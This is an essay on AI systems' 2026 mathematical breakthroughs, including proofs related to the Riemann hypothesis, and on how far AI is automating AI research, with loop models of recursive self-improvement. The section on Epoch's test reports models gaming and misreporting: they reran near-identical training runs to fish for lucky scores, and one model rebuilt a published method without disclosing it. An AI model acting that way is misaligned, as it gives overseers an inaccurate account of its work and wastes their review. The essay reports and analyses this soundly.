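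In February, Fields medalist Martin Hairer said he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing a genuinely new idea or concept. The Indian Express reported the remark in *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), an article about First Proof, a test that Hairer and several colleagues built from questions in their own unpublished research. In June, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade a second round. Between them, the four AI systems tested gave passing answers to seven of the ten problems, as Johnson reported in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

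By then a model had also solved a well-known open problem. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among *n* points on a flat surface. A square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. On May 20 OpenAI announced that its model had found arrangements in which the number grows faster than he conjectured. The newsletter Understanding AI calls this the first time a language model resolved a somewhat famous problem. People had been working through Erdős's other problems at a steady pace. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" on a public list in the 20 months before September 2025, or between five and six a month, and that some of those were rediscovered old solutions.

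In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an almost 90-year-old claim about when a certain kind of function can be reversed. On August 1 OpenAI published ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) says each result cost less than $2,000 at a public model's prices, though OpenAI's wording, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could also mean $2,000 for all ten. Willison noticed that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success.

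The next result was on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether these equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each. People had solved only one of them since 2000. In September OpenAI's agents solved a version in which an outside force pushes the fluid. It took them 88 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). On November 20 Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result that needs no outside force.

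On October 6 OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, all from the same unreleased model. Reported totals differ mainly because they count different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families, where a family is roughly one problem. Understanding AI reports 706 significant results. The number of proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, rose after the release. allAfrica's *Ai Smashes the Foundations of the Global Kingdom of Mathematics* put it at about 300 two weeks later.

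| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 4,000 | Problems OpenAI gave the model |
| 722 | Manuscripts in the release |
| 719 | Manuscripts left after OpenAI withdrew three |
| 372 | Problems solved, fully or in part |
| 127 | Solved problems with Lean code on October 6 |
| About 300 | Solved problems with a formal check by October 20 |

The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. It mostly worked from a single prompt, and an average solution used about as much computation as three hours of reasoning by one of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI has not published the list of failures, so outsiders can't tell whether the solved problems have something in common.

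The most surprising of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 and which is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread along the number line. A standard formula predicts about 78,628 primes below a million, 130 more than the true number of 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the error for numbers up to *n* never grows much faster than the square root of *n*, which is 1,000 for a million. Riemann stated it in terms of the points where a function called the zeta function equals zero. He thought that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, these points all lie on one line.

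OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros in a strip of fixed width. Mathematicians could previously rule them out only in a region that narrowed with height, as Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University explained in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. The result means that the error in estimating the number of primes up to *n* grows no faster than *n* raised to some fixed power less than 1. If that power were three-quarters, for example, the error for numbers up to a trillion could be around a billion, compared with around a million under the full hypothesis. Kontorovich thought a person who proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis would have won a Fields Medal at once.

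Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis on November 20, six weeks later. He had worked with an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude and published the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel checks that each line follows from basic axioms, and that programmers have written several versions of it in different languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to affect the others. The day after the announcement, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. They had also confirmed that the theorem in the code was the Riemann hypothesis, which the kernel can't check. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, the 250,000-page written version that many newspapers mentioned was a joke, and Alpöge apologised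 for it.

### A surprise to forecasters

Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon. In March Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that a solution requires a new type of mathematics or a new connection between two areas. In October, 35 days before the announcement, OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis was already public, but Tao still thought the Riemann hypothesis needed something beyond current AI and suggested "maybe 2050".

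According to Mowshowitz, forecasts on the site Metaculus pointed to the 2040s in July and to 2035 just before the proof, though many users don't keep their forecasts up to date. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize Problem by the end of the year. Litt lost an even-odds bet on the question.

Such a forecast depends on guesses about how fast AI will improve and how hard the problem is, and either guess may have been wrong. If the Riemann hypothesis needed a new type of mathematics, as Tao expected, AI became able to produce one decades earlier than forecast. If it didn't, mathematicians had misjudged the problem, and the proof is weaker evidence of a jump in concept formation.

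Counting solved problems measures progress without guessing how hard the problems were. People had solved one Millennium Prize Problem in 26 years, and AI systems then helped to solve two within three months. At the earlier rate, two solutions would have taken 52 years. AI Impacts would class this jump as a moderate discontinuity, even after subtracting the few months that passed.

This estimate is fragile because the list has only seven problems and the earlier rate depends on a single solution. A broader ranking also suggests a large change. Mowshowitz cites a count that the October 6 release alone included 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, though he gives no earlier rate for comparison. In August, METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) concluded that mathematical discovery had probably sped up but was hard to benchmark. The number of papers in some areas had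 doubled in less than a year, but nobody had a good way to measure the value of the additional ones.

The change was sudden in calendar time, but it went through visible intermediate steps. Models correctly answered research questions in June, settled decade-old problems in August and proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis in October. An earlier paper on Riemann's zeros, which Anthropic published on August 10 with its model as the author, credits a person with posing the problem and guiding the investigation (Claude, 2026). The gradualist claim is right that intermediate steps existed, but they came only weeks or months apart, which left little time to learn from any of them.

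Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the change was also sudden relative to computing power. Testing this would require giving the same 4,000 problems to a series of models with the same budget, and OpenAI has published results for only one model. A modest improvement in reliability could also have produced the October results, because it would make many long proofs possible at about the same time without any change in the model's concepts.

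### What Claude contributed to the Riemann proof

Alpöge has described how he and Claude divided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. The proof derives from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, the number of times a root counts. For example, (*x* − 3)² has the root 3 twice. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 roots, so if each one counts ten times, at most 100 are different. Stepanov could therefore show that an equation has few solutions by building a polynomial with a root of high multiplicity at every solution.

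Mathematicians use calculus to check multiplicity, because at a double root both the polynomial and its rate of change are zero. But the Riemann hypothesis is about whole numbers, and a number such as 72 has no rate of change. Alpöge compares the difficulty to "differentiating whole numbers".

An argument in OpenAI's October release ruled out one troublesome kind of zero, and Alpöge recognised it as Stepanov's method without multiplicity. He then studied a simplified problem in which he could combine two different ideas, one of them already new and shocking to him. That led him and Claude to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another with different symmetries. Each lift substitutes for some multiplicity, so applying several in succession should provide more of it.

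Claude suggested making the chain √*X* lifts long to deal with the primes up to *X*, which means 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million and a million lifts for the primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", presumably because the chain has no fixed length and soon becomes far longer than anyone would think of writing down. He also said the length could hardly have been anything else. It may look natural in hindsight, because √*X* is roughly the size of the error the hypothesis allows.

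Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has since broken the argument into 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, one of their central ideas is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 2 twenty times is either zero or at least 1,048,576 in size. Proving that it is also smaller than a million therefore proves that it is zero. Divisibility can thus play a role for whole numbers similar to that of multiplicity for polynomials.

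Alpöge credits Claude with tens of contributions that astonished him, but the length of the chain is the only one he spelled out for other mathematicians. He chose the approach and the analogy with Stepanov, and says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. He admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude used. His account of those parts paraphrases a summary Claude wrote, and he warns that it might make no sense. The evidence is also one person's recollection of working with his employer's product. It supports the claim that Claude found important pieces of the proof, but doesn't show whether Claude could have found the approach by itself.

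His timeline begins on October 6, the day of OpenAI's release, and ends with the proof on November 16. Within six weeks, a mathematician and another company's model had used an argument from OpenAI's model as their starting point. Hanson expected insights to spread between competitors in this way.

### Theory building and problem solving

Mathematicians distinguish solving problems from theory building, the creation of concepts and frameworks that explain why statements are true. In an example from a Hindustan Times report on the Riemann proof, a calculator could not have subtracted three from two before people had the concept of negative numbers. A good concept can also make a hard problem easy. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) describes one of his best theorems, from his research on a kind of algebraic structure, whose proof takes only a few pages once the preliminary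 definitions are right. He considers the understanding behind such definitions, more than the theorems, to be what mathematics produces.

Until the autumn, most observers thought AI was only solving problems. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) sorted AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Counterexamples can come from search alone. The mathematician Andrew Blumberg thought the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture revealed essentially nothing about AI's abilities, because there are a great many polynomials and machines can check them more easily than people can (*Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*, The Week). But the quasi-Riemann and Riemann results are proofs, so a search for counterexamples can't explain them.

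The quasi-Riemann proof fits Schneier's other category well. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, says researchers have found many familiar ideas in it. He thinks it uses things people had toyed with but perhaps lacked "the courage or the foresight or the mental capacity to put together". But at first glance, he thought the proof of the full hypothesis used "completely different ingredients".

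Those ingredients need not be new to mathematics. Rubinstein mentions elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians have studied since the nineteenth century, and Stepanov's method is more than 50 years old. Keating was comparing the proof with OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof, while Alpöge traces it to a different argument in the same release, so both can be right. Similarly, AlphaZero's idea of provoking a weakness and then giving up the queen combined two ideas familiar to chess players in an unfamiliar way.

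The size of the proof is also poor evidence of new concepts. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that on November 25 Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the 17 million lines to about 76,000, so more than 99% of the original code was unnecessary. The shorter version is still very long, and a computer proof of any length is hard for people to read. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the result, called the situation ridiculous because mathematicians knew the proof was correct without knowing what it was.

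James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, thought it was too early to say how much of the proof was a theory-building breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. But he noticed that it used "an awful lot of mathematics". If that breadth made the proof possible, the result supports Hanson's emphasis on content, since few people know so many branches of mathematics well enough to combine them.

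Alpöge doesn't claim to have built the theory either. He thinks the Riemann hypothesis should be easy and that any real difficulty in proving it shows that mathematicians have the wrong setup. In Stepanov's simpler setting, they have an object called H¹ that explains where the zeros lie, but they have no corresponding object for the whole numbers. In a post that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家澄清 Claude 证明黎曼猜想争议* summarises, he described arguments like his as raw material for finding the missing definition, so by his account the most important concept is still missing.

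Some ideas in AI proofs have turned out to be reusable, which is one sign of a real concept. According to *A new ‘golden age’ of mathematics may be dawning* (kolaking, 2026), after reading the disproof of the unit distance conjecture, human researchers needed only a week to adapt its central technique to another well-known problem, the sum-product conjecture. On November 29 the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the Riemann method to some further zeta functions. Its proof assumes three theorems from elsewhere, and somebody still has to check that the code states them correctly. The first case is better evidence because people understood the technique well enough to apply it themselves to a different problem, while the new zeta functions are close relatives of the old ones.

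Many mathematicians fear that AI will reduce the supply of new concepts. In September, soon after the Navier–Stokes result, Fields medallists published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They warned that companies testing their models on open problems could end lines of research early without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. By October, 28 medallists and more than 8,000 other people had signed it. Jordana Cepelewicz, an editor at Quanta Magazine, similarly argued in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026) that people who struggle with a problem often find new tools and questions on the way, while AI models "just skip to the end".

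The letter discusses how these incentives affect human understanding, but they also affect what models learn. Lean can automatically check whether a proof is correct but not whether a definition is good, so training on problems with checkable answers rewards theory building only when it helps with a proof.

Other mathematicians expect the understanding to follow. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that a proof and the understanding of it "are now clearly two quite different things", and that work on the Riemann hypothesis could now begin, according to Hindustan Times. Within two weeks of the announcement, several groups had written long explanations of the proof, including a team in Zagreb that used its own AI system, according to srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*. Mathematicians can inspect every step of Claude's argument, so they have a good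 chance of finding any superhuman concept it may contain. AlphaGo's famous move against Lee Sedol, by contrast, came from a network that nobody could read.

### Benson-Tilsen's test

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a 2025 exchange with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that solving many new tasks doesn't show that language models can create their own concepts. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from originating it. A child mostly works out what a chair is without help, then attaches the word "chair" to the idea. The child originates the idea even though other people already have it, much as the program AM arrived at prime numbers, which mathematicians already knew. In Benson-Tilsen's view, language models don't learn this way, and whether a system can do so is the main question behind predictions of AGI.

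Benson-Tilsen gave several reasons to think that models lacked the ability. They did badly on truly novel tasks and needed far more examples than people do. A person who knew everything a model knows could also do many things that the model couldn't. He thought a strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas, which evolution found through an enormous search but AI researchers mostly haven't. He also asked what justified many people's inference that AI would move on to creative tasks because it had mastered so many familiar ones.

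Demski agreed about many of the weaknesses but thought that new training methods could overcome them. A model that only imitates human text is unlikely to get much beyond what people can write. If people rate its answers, it is limited instead by their ability to recognise a good answer. If software checks the answers, the limit can be higher still, and the model might approach the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. It might also learn by induction. In one experiment, models trained only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could sometimes write out its code.

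The deductive closure contains every theorem that follows from the accepted axioms, including the Riemann hypothesis, but most of these theorems need proofs too long for any search to find. A good concept makes a proof shorter. A system that searched well enough could therefore prove some results without the concept that would have made them easy, and the long Riemann proof may be an example.

In discussions with readers, Benson-Tilsen was reluctant to name one feat that would change his mind. Solving a problem by introducing a new definition would not be enough, because a simple script can print thousands of definitions by combining known properties, and a few of them will be useful. He would have been more impressed if a language model had been the first to think of one of the standard notions of curvature. He also suggested removing everything about angular momentum from a model's training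 text and testing whether the model could work out the idea from examples. He later judged this experiment too vague, since physicists developed the idea gradually and it isn't clear which related concepts one would also have to remove.

His clearest standard was whether a model made new concepts about as good as a human scientist's, and about as often, in a field that needed them. If one did, he would expect much more powerful AI to be near. In mathematics, he would be surprised and alarmed if people began taking many concepts from models' reasoning and building further theory on them. He allowed that even then, such concepts might just be easier to find than he had thought, and might not require much general intelligence.

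One reader replied that a system may not need to form new concepts. Powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly, the reader argued, so a system that used the concepts already in books skilfully enough could become far more capable than people. Another argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that very intelligent people can handle more complexity at a time, have better concepts to combine and search more efficiently. Benson-Tilsen answered the first reader that he didn't think language models were skilled users of existing concepts. He also said that he regarded concept formation as a sign that a system had the properties that would make it dangerous, and had never meant it as an obstacle every dangerous system must overcome.

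The results of 2026 have made the first part of that answer out of date, at least in mathematics. A model that made progress on 372 research problems, at about three hours of computing each, is a very skilled user of existing concepts. Keating's comment that people had lacked the mental capacity to put the familiar ideas together fits the second reader's account almost exactly. Skilled use of known concepts was evidently enough for AI to surpass the best mathematicians on many problems, whether or not the Riemann proof contains anything more.

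It is less clear how far this extends beyond mathematics. Yudkowsky, who called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerous AI, expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Understanding AI considers the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The reader's reply assumes that a system can tell when it has combined concepts correctly, but most subjects have no equivalent of Lean to check this.

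The year's results fall short of Benson-Tilsen's own test but come closer than any earlier results. In May, people used a technique from a model's proof on another problem, and they may soon do the same with chains of theta lifts. That is a handful of ideas in a year when AI produced hundreds of proofs, far below the rate he had in mind. But mathematicians have had only weeks to study the later proofs, so the count could rise a good deal without further progress in AI. If a model finds the missing H¹ and mathematicians start to build on it, it would be the kind of concept he was asking for, because people have been looking for it for decades.

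## AI systems that do AI research

AI companies use their models to build better models. The training method largely determines how much a model learns from each example. An AI system that invented a better method could therefore make its successor better at forming concepts, and the successor might then find a better method still. This would be Yudkowsky's loop acting directly on concept formation. By mid-2026 models were doing much of the programming in AI research, but they had done worse when researchers tested them on new ideas.

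### Rediscovering a training method

Epoch AI designed InnovationEval, a test in which a model has to invent a training technique as good as one that people recently published and the model has never seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports the first results.

The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). When a model learns to write code by trial and error, it usually gets a single score for each attempt, so it can't tell which part of a long program was wrong. But failed programs often produce error messages that describe the problem. With SDPO, the model uses these messages to teach itself. It gets guidance on many parts of its answer instead of one score for the whole, so it can learn more from each failure.

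Epoch asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve on a strong existing method. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and no internet access. The models had to think of ideas, program them, run experiments and decide what to try next. Epoch then compared each model's improvement over the existing method with that of SDPO, a method developed by people. For example, if the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a new method that scored 51.5 would have achieved 15% of the human gain.

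Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar running times and counted only the part of the method within the task's scope, Sol achieved 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average score about 1.5 points above the mean. Both models identified this problem in their recorded reasoning, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". The write-ups hardly acknowledged the earlier work behind the methods. A person would therefore have to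 check everything such a model reported, which would use up some of the time it saved.

The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data, so Epoch could test whether exposure to the idea was enough. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without disclosing that it had. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several bad experiments. In a separate run, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so a lack of new ideas can't be the models' only limitation.

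A single technique is a small basis for a general conclusion, and this one was a demanding standard. Researchers publish the ideas that worked, and another human team with the same budget might not have matched SDPO either. Fable 5's score is especially hard to interpret because Anthropic deliberately limited that model's abilities in frontier AI research, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*

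### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended research, in which no single score defines success. They gave AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, then had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to models that make predictions from tables has changed in character. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional money for experiments.

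The authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. But the agents had done all the engineering except for one software fault, which the researchers had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents responded badly when those ideas performed poorly. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours on the basis of small tests. It used the remaining 110 hours to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this "a huge leap". The other agent had planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods, but settled on the first after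 five hours.

Other AI systems reviewed the agents' drafts and found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but never started over with a different approach. They had little of what Byrnes calls discernment. When an experiment fails, a researcher has to judge whether the idea was wrong or the test was too weak, and may need to describe the problem in new terms, which is close to concept formation. Kirgis and colleagues call the weakness a lack of creative problem solving, but some of their coauthors thought the agents had reasoned badly or become fixed on their first approach.

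A second run on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced most of the same failures. Sol used more realistic data than Opus had, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left for the experiments that mattered.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement was near. They disclosed this and published the reviews. Bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the AI reviewers had made many of the same criticisms. A bigger uncertainty is how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. A company might greatly improve its models by working on well-defined measures, without needing an agent that could write a good conference paper.

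Kirgis and colleagues' agents could do the engineering, while Epoch's models failed even when they knew the method. These results seem to conflict, but running an experiment is easier than getting a new method to work as well as it did for its inventors, who had to keep adjusting it after disappointing results. Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO, a method known to work, much as Kirgis and colleagues' agents abandoned their early hypotheses. If agents drop good ideas this quickly, more ideas would help them less than one might expect.

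### Small gains and large ones

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible, allows a comparison of human and AI contributions to the same problem. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the AI evaluation organisation METR had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with a budget of up to $10,000 each. Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress.

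METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain. It then calculated the budget at which each model would achieve the same improvement as a person. This was at most $3,300, and for larger budgets it was cheaper to employ people. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many weren't very original.

People have made much larger gains in the same contest. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* cites Muon, a training technique from original research in October 2024 that cut the time by 21%. About 15 successive gains of 1.5% would equal that. The comparison is unfair to the AI systems, which started from a far more polished program with less left to improve. The essay also describes an AI system that beat the best human programmers by more than 15% on code that helps the biology program AlphaFold run on graphics chips. The experts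 who set the task said its strategy was "similar to the current best humans, but executed better". The result was superhuman, but the concepts behind it were familiar, as Keating also found with the quasi-Riemann proof.

A broader test in November showed similar limits in the models. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models, given 12 hours and powerful graphics chips, fell below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research challenges.

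### The speed-up at Anthropic

Models that do poorly at inventing methods can still make researchers much faster. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* describes how Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from fairly vague instructions. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. Sol is also the model that got only 15% of the way to SDPO. METR (2026) judged in June that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible.

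The best evidence about a whole company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ranges behind this conclusion. Other reports give Anthropic's own measures, which are much higher.

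| Measure | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's benchmark index since October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Code written per developer | 8 times |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times |

The last two figures are poor guides to research progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports Anthropic's admission that counting lines of code almost certainly exaggerates the gain. The productivity figure comes from informal polls of staff using the company's strongest internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR considered these polls very weak evidence.

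Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, a figure METR stressed was very uncertain. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the acceleration.

If the pace of Anthropic's progress has risen from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI contributes 0.8 of the present 2, or 40% of the progress, not 80%. With the same 80%, that share would be about 18% if the true speed-up were 1.3, and about 53% if it were 3.

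A person's productivity can also rise much more than a company's. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work in a research project 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes 0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 of its former time, so it goes about twice as fast. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, the project would go only 2.2 times as fast. If AI could speed up 90% of the work 12-fold, the project would go 5.7 times as fast. The unchanged part might include waiting for experiments and deciding what is worth trying. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* begins to show what that part contains by listing more than 60 kinds of task in AI research and rating how far AI automates each.

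The automated part of AI research seems to be growing quickly. Anthropic reported that the share of its internal research done with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites an extrapolation from the company's data in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and almost fully automates it by the end of that year. A few months of data can't support much confidence in either date. Working with little supervision also doesn't require new ideas, since a model can carry out a well-understood project alone.

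Anthropic drew a similar distinction in June. According to The Decoder's report on Luna, the company said that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction, and that Claude could do the incremental work between major paradigm shifts. People still made those shifts, which are the closest thing in AI research to forming a new concept. METR's interviews also suggested that most of the acceleration came from AI assisting people, though there were some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

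METR's index has a similar limitation. It covers tasks with answers that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate how fast the models are improving in general. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published report, so outsiders can't fully examine the case. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, saying that explaining what was driving the speed-up could help others go faster.

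Customers could easily have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz points out that the released models alone are consistent with a single step up in 2026 and no lasting change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only if one includes Anthropic's unreleased models, the newest of which finished training in the autumn. METR also found that the company's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a problem for the gradualist claim, because the public can't learn from intermediate systems it never sees.

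The tests and the speed-up may also differ partly because they involved different models. Kirgis and colleagues mainly tested Opus 4.8, and Epoch's first results came from Sol and a deliberately restricted Fable 5, while Anthropic's researchers were using stronger, unreleased models. The negative results are therefore evidence about public models in the summer of 2026 and might not hold for the internal models of that autumn.

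### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast host, argued in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI advanced quickly. Software can check a proof, and it can also measure how well a newly trained model predicts text or solves problems, so AI systems can practise both kinds of work without a person judging each attempt. Mathematics also shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date. As of February, Hairer had seen no plausible example of a new idea from a language model. In October a model proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and in November another helped prove the full Riemann hypothesis.

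But checking an idea in AI research usually takes more work than checking a proof. Testing a new training method requires training a model, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. The models failed at Epoch's task even though it had a measurable score, partly because they mistook random variation for success or misrepresented it as success. That error can't occur when checking a formal proof. Patel's comparison is therefore strongest for well-defined improvements that researchers can test easily, and weaker for the open-ended questions that Kirgis and colleagues studied.

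AI can speed up research without starting a foom. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the loop in which AI helps improve AI would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In the chain-reaction model from the foom debate, that would put *k*, the average number of further improvements each one leads to, between 0.1 and 0.2, when it needs to be at least 1. Each original improvement would then produce a total of 1 ÷ (1 − *k*) improvements, counting itself, so ten improvements made by people would become between 11.1 and 12.5 before the process died out.

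As the loop gets stronger, the total grows slowly at first, then very fast. Ten improvements become about 17 at *k* = 0.4, 50 at 0.8, and 200 at 0.95. A loop with a tenth of the threshold strength would reach the threshold after 3.3 doublings, and one with a fifth would reach it after 2.3. Naam's estimate is therefore reassuring about the present loop, but less so about the next few years if the loop's strength is growing quickly.

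METR's figures suggest a stronger loop than Naam's. In this model, once the process has settled down, *k* equals the share of improvements caused by earlier ones. If AI contributes 40% of Anthropic's progress, *k* is about 0.4, and the loop would have to become 2.5 times stronger to sustain itself. This estimate is rough because it treats everything AI contributes as the result of earlier improvements in AI, gives AI full credit for work that people directed, ignores delays, and relies on METR's uncertain 80%. But it puts the loop below the threshold, so a doubling of the pace is compatible with Naam's conclusion that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

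The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas emphasise diminishing returns, meaning that each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose a company has just doubled its pace, so that it makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Suppose also that it must make that much progress again to double its pace a second time, and that its pace stays constant between doublings.

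| Progress needed for each later doubling | Next doubling takes | The one after | The third |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same as for the last | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Three times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months |

In the first case, the company goes through infinitely many doublings in two years, like the fastest curve in Yudkowsky's feedback equation. In the second, it speeds up at a steady exponential rate. In the third, it keeps speeding up, but each doubling takes longer than the last. All three cases look the same for the first year, and METR's measurements cover only about a year of faster progress at Anthropic, so they can't yet show which case is closest to the truth.

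METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power and data, and saw no evidence that any would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It changed its mind about them several times during the investigation and was not confident in the result. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees signs of acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss as well. But even researchers who take an intelligence explosion seriously concede that the argument for one has limits, as Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and their coauthors do in an October 2026 paper.

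A loop could also become self-sustaining without producing many new concepts. Agents might make training more efficient through thousands of small, testable improvements like those they already contribute to the NanoGPT contest. Hanson would recognise this as progress by accumulation, though it might happen within one company and much faster than he expected. Concept formation would then improve only if the more efficient training also made models better at it. SDPO might do this, since helping models learn more from each failure might improve their concepts as well as their code. If agents learned to find methods like SDPO themselves, people would no longer have to supply the ideas for each new round of improvement.

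## Commercial language models and the claim of gradual progress

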